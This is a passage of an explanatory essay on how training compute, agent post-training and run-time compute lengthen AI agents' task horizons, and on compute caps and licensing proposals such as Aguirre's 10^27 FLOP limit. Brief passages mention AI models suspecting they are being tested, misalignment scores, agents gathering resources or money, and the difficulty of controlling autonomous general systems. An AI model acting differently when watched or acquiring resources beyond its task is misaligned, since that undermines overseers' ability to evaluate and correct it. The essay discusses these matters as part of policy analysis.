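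The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. If they are right, and if developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

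### The test on two families of models

Checking whether γ is constant requires models that differ in training compute but not in method. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because each comes in several sizes that were trained in nearly the same way. If the theoretical model is right, plots of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be straight lines with the same slope.

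The analysis used 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark, spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. It gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The lines leveled off at the top, plausibly because the largest Llama model used its compute inefficiently. The Llama models all learned from the same body of text, which was small for a model of that size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that a well-balanced training run would need to predict text equally well. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.454. At that slope, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

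This is decent evidence that training compute lengthens the tasks models can complete, but it is limited because the 30 data points come from only two model families and most of the horizons are inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The team measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. Some leveling-off remained after the adjustment, and a curve with an R² of 0.972 fits slightly better than a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, and they add that other theories would also predict a constant slope.

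### The forecast, and what has happened since

OpenAI projected that its compute would grow at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Using these projections in the model, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if compute had kept growing as before. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The delays also grow if the slope declines with scale, in which case week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

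The forecast assumes that only compute limits research. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption therefore matters little while people do the research, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems take over that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

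So far, horizons have grown faster than either line in the forecast. At one doubling every seven months, week-long tasks should arrive in late 2027 or 2028 even without a slowdown, a little over a year before month-long ones. GPT-6 Astra reached tasks of about a work week in 2026. If the length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, month-long tasks are only about seven months further off. METR has changed its tasks since the original study, so the old and new figures are not perfectly comparable, but a pace nearly twice as fast is too large a change to ignore. In the model, compute growth would have had to speed up by a similar factor, and OpenAI's projections showed no such speedup.

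A rough calculation suggests that training compute accounts for only a modest part of recent progress. On a different benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts GPT-4 at about 24 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 38 hours, 94 times as long. Suppose that Opus 4.6 took as much training compute as Grok 4, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This guess is probably high, because Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26. That much compute would be 24 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. With a slope of 0.454, the increase would make the horizon 4.2 times as long, leaving a factor of 22 that would have to come from something else.

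The remaining factor could be better pretraining methods, more effective post-training or heavier use of compute at run time. The slope comes from 2024 models and may not apply to newer ones, and the WeirdML horizons rely on a language model's guesses about how long the tasks would take people. Even so, the remaining factor is large. This is compatible with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which such gains come from experiments that also use compute. But a cap on the compute used in a single training run would not directly limit those experiments.

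### A 35-billion-parameter agent

Post-training is the easiest of these other sources to examine, because some developers publish their recipes. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (Agents-A1 Team, 2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The team trained it on long tasks, aiming to match models about thirty times its size. By "horizon" the team means the length of an agent's *trajectory*, the record of everything it reads, writes and does during a task. METR's horizon is measured in human time instead, and the team gives no METR horizon for the agent.

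Ordinary web text rarely records how someone solved a problem, including the failed attempts, so the team had to produce such records. For some of them, a program follows links between encyclopedia pages, then hides the name of the last page and writes a question whose answer is that name. An agent tries to answer it by searching the web, and the team keeps the record only if the answer is right and the agent didn't simply guess. The machine learning tasks are programming competitions in which the agent writes code, runs it, reads the score and tries again.

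Training then has three stages:

1. The model imitates about 100,000 trajectories, averaging 45,000 tokens each, from web research, engineering, science, instruction following and general tool use.
2. The team trains separate "teacher" models, each for one domain. Some learn from further examples and some from reinforcement learning. The search teacher practices on about 2,000 questions, and the tool-use teacher on just 64 hard tasks that it repeats many times.
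3. The teachers pass on their skills to the model from the first stage. That model attempts a task, and the teacher for that domain rates the most likely alternatives for each token. The model then shifts its own probabilities towards the teacher's.

The third stage was necessary because the first had damaged some abilities. For example, learning to work in many short steps with tools had lowered the model's score on expert questions from 47.4 to 41.6, and the third stage raised it to 47.6. The Agents-A1 Team attributes the drop to a conflict between that way of working and the long, uninterrupted reasoning that helps on other tasks. A developer who wants a broad agent therefore has to do more than collect long examples.

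### What the small agent cost

The Agents-A1 team started from an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and does not say how much compute was used to train it. The model's name indicates that it uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, the same as ROME. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 5,600 trillion tokens of training text, by the rule used for ROME's training compute. That is more than 150 times what the Qwen Team used for the previous generation, so the base model's training compute was almost certainly far below 10^26 FLOP.

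The first stage of agent training used far less compute than pretraining. A hundred thousand trajectories of 45,000 tokens make 4.5 billion tokens, and by the same rule, training on them took about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. This is less than Epoch AI's figure for AlphaZero. The rule leaves out some of the extra computation for long inputs, but even ten times as much compute would be a small fraction of what pretraining used. The team does not publish enough information to estimate the compute for the other two stages.

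The agent also learned from search trajectories and scientific reasoning examples that the team collected by having unnamed "strong models" do the tasks. The team does not report the size of those models or the compute used to train them. Some of the agent's skill may therefore come from training runs much larger than its own, as with ROME.

### How it compares with much larger models

The table gives scores on eight of the sixteen tests the team reports. Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are open models with a trillion parameters or more.

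| Test | Base model | Agents-A1 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 61.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| Questions that require tools (GAIA) | 59.8 | 96.0 | 80.6 | 98.1 | 87.4 |
| Expert questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 48.2 | 52.2 |
| Research-level science (FrontierScience-Research) | 2.5 | 40.0 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
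| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 37.1 | 44.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench-Lite) | 24.2 | 43.9 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 72.7 |
| Simulated delivery and travel services (VitaBench) | 26.0 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Work with a large materials-science program (MatTools) | 21.0 | 47.1 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 |

Agents-A1 beats all three larger models on five of the sixteen tests, but this count overstates its strength. Three of the five are science tests on which Agents-A1 had tools and the larger models did not. The team's reason for this difference was that tools can hurt models not trained to use them. The other two wins are on a search test and a test of following detailed instructions.

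The improvement over the base model is more impressive than the comparison with much larger models. In one 12-hour run, the agent built a detector for right whale calls. It found that the training and test recordings came from different periods, changed its method accordingly, and reached a gold-medal score.

Across all 22 machine-learning competitions, though, Agents-A1 won a medal 44% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5.5. The team thinks these tasks are harder for Agents-A1 because the agent has to keep track of a goal, remember past decisions and avoid repeating failed experiments. Long tasks are supposed to require these abilities, and the small model remains furthest behind in them.

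### Whether the skill carries over

Most of these tests resemble the agent's training, which included web searches, machine-learning competitions and simulated tool use. The team names VitaBench and another of the tests as examples of where it got tools for the training tasks. The results therefore show that training can help a small model do more within familiar types of work, but not that it makes the model flexible.

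Two results suggest some wider transfer. The search teacher, which was trained only on search, improved by about three points on the expert questions. In a demonstration, the finished agent reconstructed the path of a 2008 cyclone, choosing the dataset, writing the code and interpreting the results. Earth science was not a training domain, although the task drew on search and programming, which were. The developers chose this case, so it shows that the agent can do such a task but not how often it would succeed.

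Performance on reading long documents, which needs little tool use, hardly improved (59.0 to 60.2). None of the tests put the agent in a game with unknown rules, as ARC-AGI-3 does, or required it to obtain access or money.

### Compute at run time

An agent can also handle longer tasks if its operator lets it work for longer. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute varied the number of tokens agents could use on each task. An agent can spend the extra tokens on one long attempt, which gives it time to notice and fix mistakes, or on several separate attempts.

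On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. By the slope Whitfill and colleagues found, the same sevenfold increase would take about 70 times as much training compute. The comparison is rough because it mixes different tasks and success rates, but it gives an idea of how much a developer can gain without more training.

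The extra computation is small next to training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs around 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, which is one ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. But token use rises quickly with task length. AISI found that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until it had at least 30 million tokens.

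Bigger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. They didn't help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Larger token budgets also help newer models more than older ones. One recent model's task length rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the larger budget, a smaller gain than the best models made. Across the past year's models, task length grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Run-time compute therefore seems to multiply an ability the model already has, and a weak model can't make up for its weakness just by working longer.

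### Why some models gain more from longer runs

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined this relation in ten categories of research and engineering tasks, with four or five models in each. They summarized each model's general abilities from its scores on 29 other benchmarks. From that profile they predicted both how well it would do at the start of a task and how fast it would improve. Their formula for a model's average score q, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

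$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{A}\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau_0}\right)^{\kappa}$$

where τ is the share of the computing budget used so far and τ₀ the share used at the first measurement. A (which here has nothing to do with algorithmic efficiency) sets the starting score and κ the rate of improvement. If a model starts at 0.4 and κ is 0.5, using four times as much computation doubles the odds on the left, which raises the score to 0.57.

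Starting well and improving steadily depended on different abilities. In formal mathematics, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores but later diverged. In systems and software engineering, skill at working with large code projects correlated with high final scores, while scientific reasoning was more closely associated with continued improvement late in a run. These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only five models, and they may not replicate.

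Zheng and colleagues fitted the formula to the early part of each run and used it to forecast the rest. The typical error was 2.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.1 when they assumed that scores would stop rising and 2.5 when they fitted a separate curve to each model without using its ability profile. Knowing a model's general abilities therefore improved the forecasts only slightly.

The clearer result is that the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, even as average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9. Of those no longer improving, some had stalled and others had made their gains early. A rule that predicted when to stop reduced running time by about a third and lowered scores by only 2 or 3%.

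AISI compared newer models with older ones, and Zheng and colleagues compared models by benchmark scores. Both found that run-time compute works better with more capable models, but neither comparison separates the effect of large training runs from that of good training methods.

### Length and flexibility

A long time horizon shows that an agent can complete long tasks in one kind of work, while flexibility is mostly the ability to switch between kinds. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent that knew nothing else could in principle have a month-long horizon on them and still fail at cooking or legal work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

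The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. This makes measurement fair, but it leaves out much of what flexible goal pursuit involves. The agent doesn't have to decide what the goal should mean or find money, accounts or extra computing power. Long tasks do require planning, and METR's typical example is debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals a new fault. But we can infer very little from an agent's horizon about whether it would collect resources, or how it would treat a change of goal halfway through.

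Agents do worse when the work is less tidy. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the estimates from a general index of capability rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is far too wide for the conversion alone to explain.

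Even within software, difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks get little harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but they do get harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The benefit of extra training compute may also differ between those ranges, which is another reason to be cautious about a single slope measured on older models.

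### Whether large training compute is a requirement

More training compute probably lets an agent finish longer tasks if the method stays the same. The compute link is the stronger claim that an agent can't be general without a lot of training compute. Agents-A1 is evidence against that claim, at least for the range of tasks it was tested on. Those tasks run from web research to physics problems, a wider range than the small game-playing networks managed.

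A defender of the link with training compute could answer that the small agent, like ROME, borrowed its skills from other models. This is a good answer about the first agent with a given ability, but developers of later agents need only that agent's outputs.

Whitfill and colleagues' own equation also allows the horizon to keep growing without larger training runs. If training compute stayed constant while experimental compute grew as before, only the first of the two terms in the brackets would disappear. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, and at that value the horizon would grow at about half its former rate. That estimate comes from a period when training runs were growing too, and developers might learn less from experiments if they could never try the results at a larger scale.

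Agents-A1 won far fewer medals than the trillion-parameter models on the hardest engineering tasks, and this gap is the best remaining support for the link. The gap may be due partly to training compute and partly to better data or post-training. Developers could check this by applying the Agents-A1 recipe to base models trained with different amounts of compute, then testing the resulting agents on kinds of work the recipe does not include.

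## A proposed cap of 10^27 operations and the agents it would allow

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a computing limit of 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used to train a model at the time. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He asks governments to prevent AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, while leaving companies free to build many kinds of more limited tools.

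### Where Aguirre sees the danger

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how broad their abilities are) and intelligence (how well they do cognitive tasks). The most dangerous systems would have high levels of all three, a combination that Aguirre considered unique to humans in early 2025. They could replace people outright and would be very hard to control.

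Aguirre lists a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and AlphaGo among the least problematic systems. Each has at most one of the properties to a high degree. The auction bot bids without asking anyone and may waste its owner's money, but it can only bid. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but can't do anything else. A small language model will discuss almost any subject, but it isn't capable or independent enough to do much harm.

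The auction bot and AlphaGo are both fixed-domain agents. Unlike AlphaGo, the bot spends real money. Its domain is small only because the auction accepts nothing from it except bids.

Aguirre warns that the three properties are hard to separate. Greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous.

### What the proposal would require

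Developers would report the compute behind any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments would ban anything above 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Regulators would also license systems according to their risk.

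Aguirre's total includes every computation that could have affected a model's output, including fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any larger model whose outputs it learned from. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out trial models that people discarded. Agents like ROME, which learned partly from larger models, would therefore have a higher total than the compute used in their own training. Even so, ten of those larger models would have to average almost 10^26 FLOP each to bring ROME near the cap.

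The speed limit, about 10^20 FLOP per second, is also generous. Aguirre estimates that 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second is enough for a model to handle text as fast as a person, although a model that reasons at length before answering may need around 10^20. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the limit corresponds to about 100,000 chips. If a regulator had counted the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack as one system, each could have used more than 80 H100s before the group reached the limit.

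The computation used for an agent's earlier outputs counts towards the total for later ones, so an agent running at the maximum allowed speed with no significant human input would reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. This would limit very large agents that work without supervision, but an ordinary agent uses so little computation that it could run for years.

Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers could build in a lock that requires regular permission from a regulator, or a list of the other chips that each one may connect to. Clusters that can perform 10^18 FLOP per second would need closer checks. A cluster just below that level would take over 30 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so it would be nearly useless for breaking the cap in secret. But at full speed it could match ROME's training compute in nine days.

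### Aguirre does not rely on the cap alone

Aguirre wants the cap mainly to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. For systems nearer the human level, Aguirre calls a compute limit a blunt tool, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Unless the limit were quite low, it probably would not stop a general agent powerful enough to cause serious social disruption. Aguirre would use liability and licensing to deal with those agents.

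A table of forecasts in the essay helps explain why. It lists abilities in which AI was below human experts, based mostly on models from mid-2024. For each one, Aguirre estimates how likely AI is to reach the human level by scaling up current methods, by combining them with other known techniques, or only through new techniques. These are the abilities most relevant to flexible goal pursuit:

| Ability | Scaling current methods | Adding known techniques | New techniques |
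|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting in pursuit of goals) | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Flexible problem-solving | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| World models | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Self-direction (forming its own goals) | 40% | 45% | 15% |

The main known technique for giving a language model agency is a "wrapper", software that lets the model take actions. For planning, Aguirre mentioned similar software and better training. Aguirre therefore expected agency to come mostly from what developers add to a model, and gave only a 5% chance that scaling alone would bring agency to human level.

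These are one person's guesses, and they don't include an estimate of how much compute the known techniques need. A wrapper is of little use around a model with no knowledge. But the forecast for agency seems accurate so far, since ROME and Agents-A1 both improved a lot from agent training that added little compute.

### The cap and the models of 2026

By Kaplan's figure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the training compute that Aguirre's cap would allow. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, adds that many used far less. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it does not slow its research. Compute would still matter because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement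 learning.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes post-training, but Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" models could exclude the strongest ones, the Mythos and Fable series. Nesov tentatively estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next model, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. If Nesov is right, the cap would have allowed every Claude model so far but not the next, larger one.

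Kaplan's figure creates a more serious problem for the liability rules. Aguirre would exempt developers from strict liability if their models fall below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. If lawmakers set it at 10^26 operations, the highest level the proposal permits, many of the Claude models of 2026 might qualify, however autonomous and general they were. Aguirre's broad way of counting could put some of them above the threshold, because it also includes any model whose outputs went into the training data. Lawmakers could also choose a lower threshold or drop the exemption.

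### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A cap of 10^27 also becomes less strict each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They first had to compare models from different years that had never taken the same tests, so they placed models and tests on a single scale:

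$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of test b, and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

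They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. What took 10^27 FLOP with the methods of March 2025 should then take, two years later,

$$\frac{10^{27}}{6^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is only about a third more than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. By December 2026, 21 months after Aguirre's essay, the equivalent is already about 4 × 10^25. The result depends heavily on how fast the required compute falls. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found a 2.5-fold fall per year, while a rougher check by Ho and colleagues gives a range of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

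| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In one made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. A rate of algorithmic progress measured on the largest runs may therefore overstate how much compute a developer with a small budget can save.

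The estimate also treats capability as one number. This works fairly well on average, and the number predicts METR's time horizons reasonably well (R² = 0.85). But Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding test and worse on one that involves images, so efficiency in agent work may have improved at a different rate from efficiency overall.

Aguirre anticipated much of this, writing that if the 2.5-fold rate held for the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long", and his proposal lets an international agency lower the cap. If the rate were sixfold a year, the agency would have to halve the cap about every four and a half months to keep the same capability out of reach. The cap would fall below GPT-4's training compute in a little over two years, and below 4 × 10^22, the higher estimate for AlphaZero, in under six. By then developers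 could presumably train something like AlphaZero with less compute too, but a cap at that level would start to threaten the specialized systems that Aguirre wants to protect.

### Lower thresholds

Other rules and proposals use much smaller numbers, though not always for the same purpose:

| Source | Training compute | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force |
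| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety duties for developers | Enacted |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Registration | Rescinded |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI researchers | 10^22, 10^24 | Monitoring above the lower figure, a ban above the higher | Draft treaty |

The EU's AI Act allows general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but presumes that they have capabilities that could pose risks across the whole EU market. The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption for its model, and the Commission can designate smaller models as subject to the same duties. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

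机器之心 notes that the California and New York thresholds would not cover any leading model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes much stricter limits than Aguirre. Its researchers drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which bans training above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, because people already have copies of many open models and could improve them substantially. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these limits and applies the treaty to clusters with the computing power of 16 or more H100 chips.

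Even these limits would not clearly rule out an agent like ROME. Its estimated total of 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP is below the threshold for the training ban, and its agent training was probably well below the threshold for the post-training ban. Inspectors would monitor the original pretraining, and might object to it, because it took more than 10^22 FLOP. According to the draft, 16 H100s need around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a group limited to that many chips would need almost a year and a half to match ROME's total.

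MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, so the cap would weaken more slowly. This is a consistent answer to the efficiency problem, but it is far more intrusive than the cap alone, since governments would have to regulate what researchers study as well as what companies train.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Compute thresholds are easier to defend when they only decide which models to examine, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability, regulators can measure and verify it, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use a threshold to trigger notification and testing, and let the test results inform any restrictions.

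Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some filter, every small company would have to pay for expensive safety tests. The obvious alternatives, such as the number of users, are less closely related to a model's abilities than compute is, and regulators often learn them only after the model is released.

A filter can also have a much lower compute threshold than a ban, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter loses only some time and money on tests, whereas a ban would keep the model from people entirely. This is a good argument for the EU's approach. But the case for filters rested on the assumption that the models trained with the most compute would show new dangers first, and Kaplan's disclosure weakens that assumption.

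Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind, raises three objections to the usual way of counting:

- Some training compute adds much more capability than the rest. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.
- Rules often leave out relevant compute. A small model can learn from a large one at little cost: DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Developers also use compute to generate training text and to build the models that score answers during reinforcement learning.
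- Tools and inference compute improve a model after training. Claude Code, for example, made Claude much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

Aguirre's counting method addresses most of the second objection because it includes the operations used to run teacher models and prepare data. It addresses less of the first because it weights every operation equally, which makes reasoning training more attractive under a fixed total. The speed limit affects how much a model can compute while using tools, but not how useful those tools are.

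Epoch AI suggests researching better measures, combining compute with tests of ability, and regulating particular uses or whole companies, but it does not conclude that regulators should abandon thresholds. It also doubts that periodically lowering the threshold will be enough. Lowering it could compensate for better pretraining, but nobody understands how much the newer training methods add or how they interact.

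### Other things to limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs. Kaplan objects mainly that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to figures in 机器之心, GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of capability, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

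Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic gave four models the same post-training, and the larger ones behaved better in automated tests. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

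Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how companies divide their compute instead of the size of a training run. Companies would disclose their use of compute to an auditor and shift much of it from improving AI to serving customers and safety research. In their example, the share spent on improving AI falls from 64% to 19%. This would restrict experiments that a cap on single runs does not cover. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent a disaster by itself.

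None of these measures concerns what an agent is able to do, but Aguirre's licensing tiers do. They depend mostly on how many of the three properties a system has:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | Guarantees about control, security and a permanent off switch |
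| Any system above the compute caps | Banned | Banned |

AlphaZero would need at most a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low, because it is strong only in intelligence. ROME would probably count as general and autonomous but not as an expert, so its developers would have to register it and get approval before releasing it, even though the compute cap would never affect it. An expert hacking agent that knew only computer networks would be in the same tier as ROME. Aguirre would let regulators put especially dangerous specialists in a higher tier and gives expert virology as an example.

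This part of the proposal suits flexible agents better than the cap does, but it would be harder to apply, because people will disagree more about whether a model matches experts "across a broad range of tasks" than about how many operations it used. A system counts as autonomous if someone can easily make it perform long, complex tasks, and by late 2026 that describes almost any good language model. The rule would rightly cover chat models that users could turn into agents, but it would leave few strong general models in the "passive" category that Aguirre hopes developers will choose. Regulators would also struggle to find small agents that people build privately from downloaded models.

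### General capability without a general agent

Aguirre thinks people could get most of the benefits of AI without fully autonomous general systems, by combining limited ones under human control. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who developed a version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler imagines a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a proof. Some services develop new ones. The collection as a whole could eventually do any task that a general agent could do, though no single service would pursue broad goals of its own.

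On Drexler's account, general capability does not require a general agent. If so, a cap that ruled out the largest general models would still leave many ways to do useful work. Aguirre adds that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 1/100,000 as much training compute as GPT-4, and that a cap would encourage developers to choose modular designs over ever larger single models.

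Limits on individual models could also miss agents built by combining services. Suppose a coordinating program takes a goal from a user, chooses services, passes results between them and buys more computing power when it runs short. That program and its services would together be a flexible agent, even if every service were narrow and took little compute to train. Aguirre's accounting would add up the compute behind all the services that contributed to a result, but the total could easily stay below 10^27.

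People set the goals for Drexler's collection of services and decide how to connect them, which keeps the collection from becoming such an agent. Companies have a strong reason to automate those decisions, because customers like to hand over a whole job at once. Limiting training compute would not keep people in charge of those decisions, so a government that wanted that would have to require it directly.
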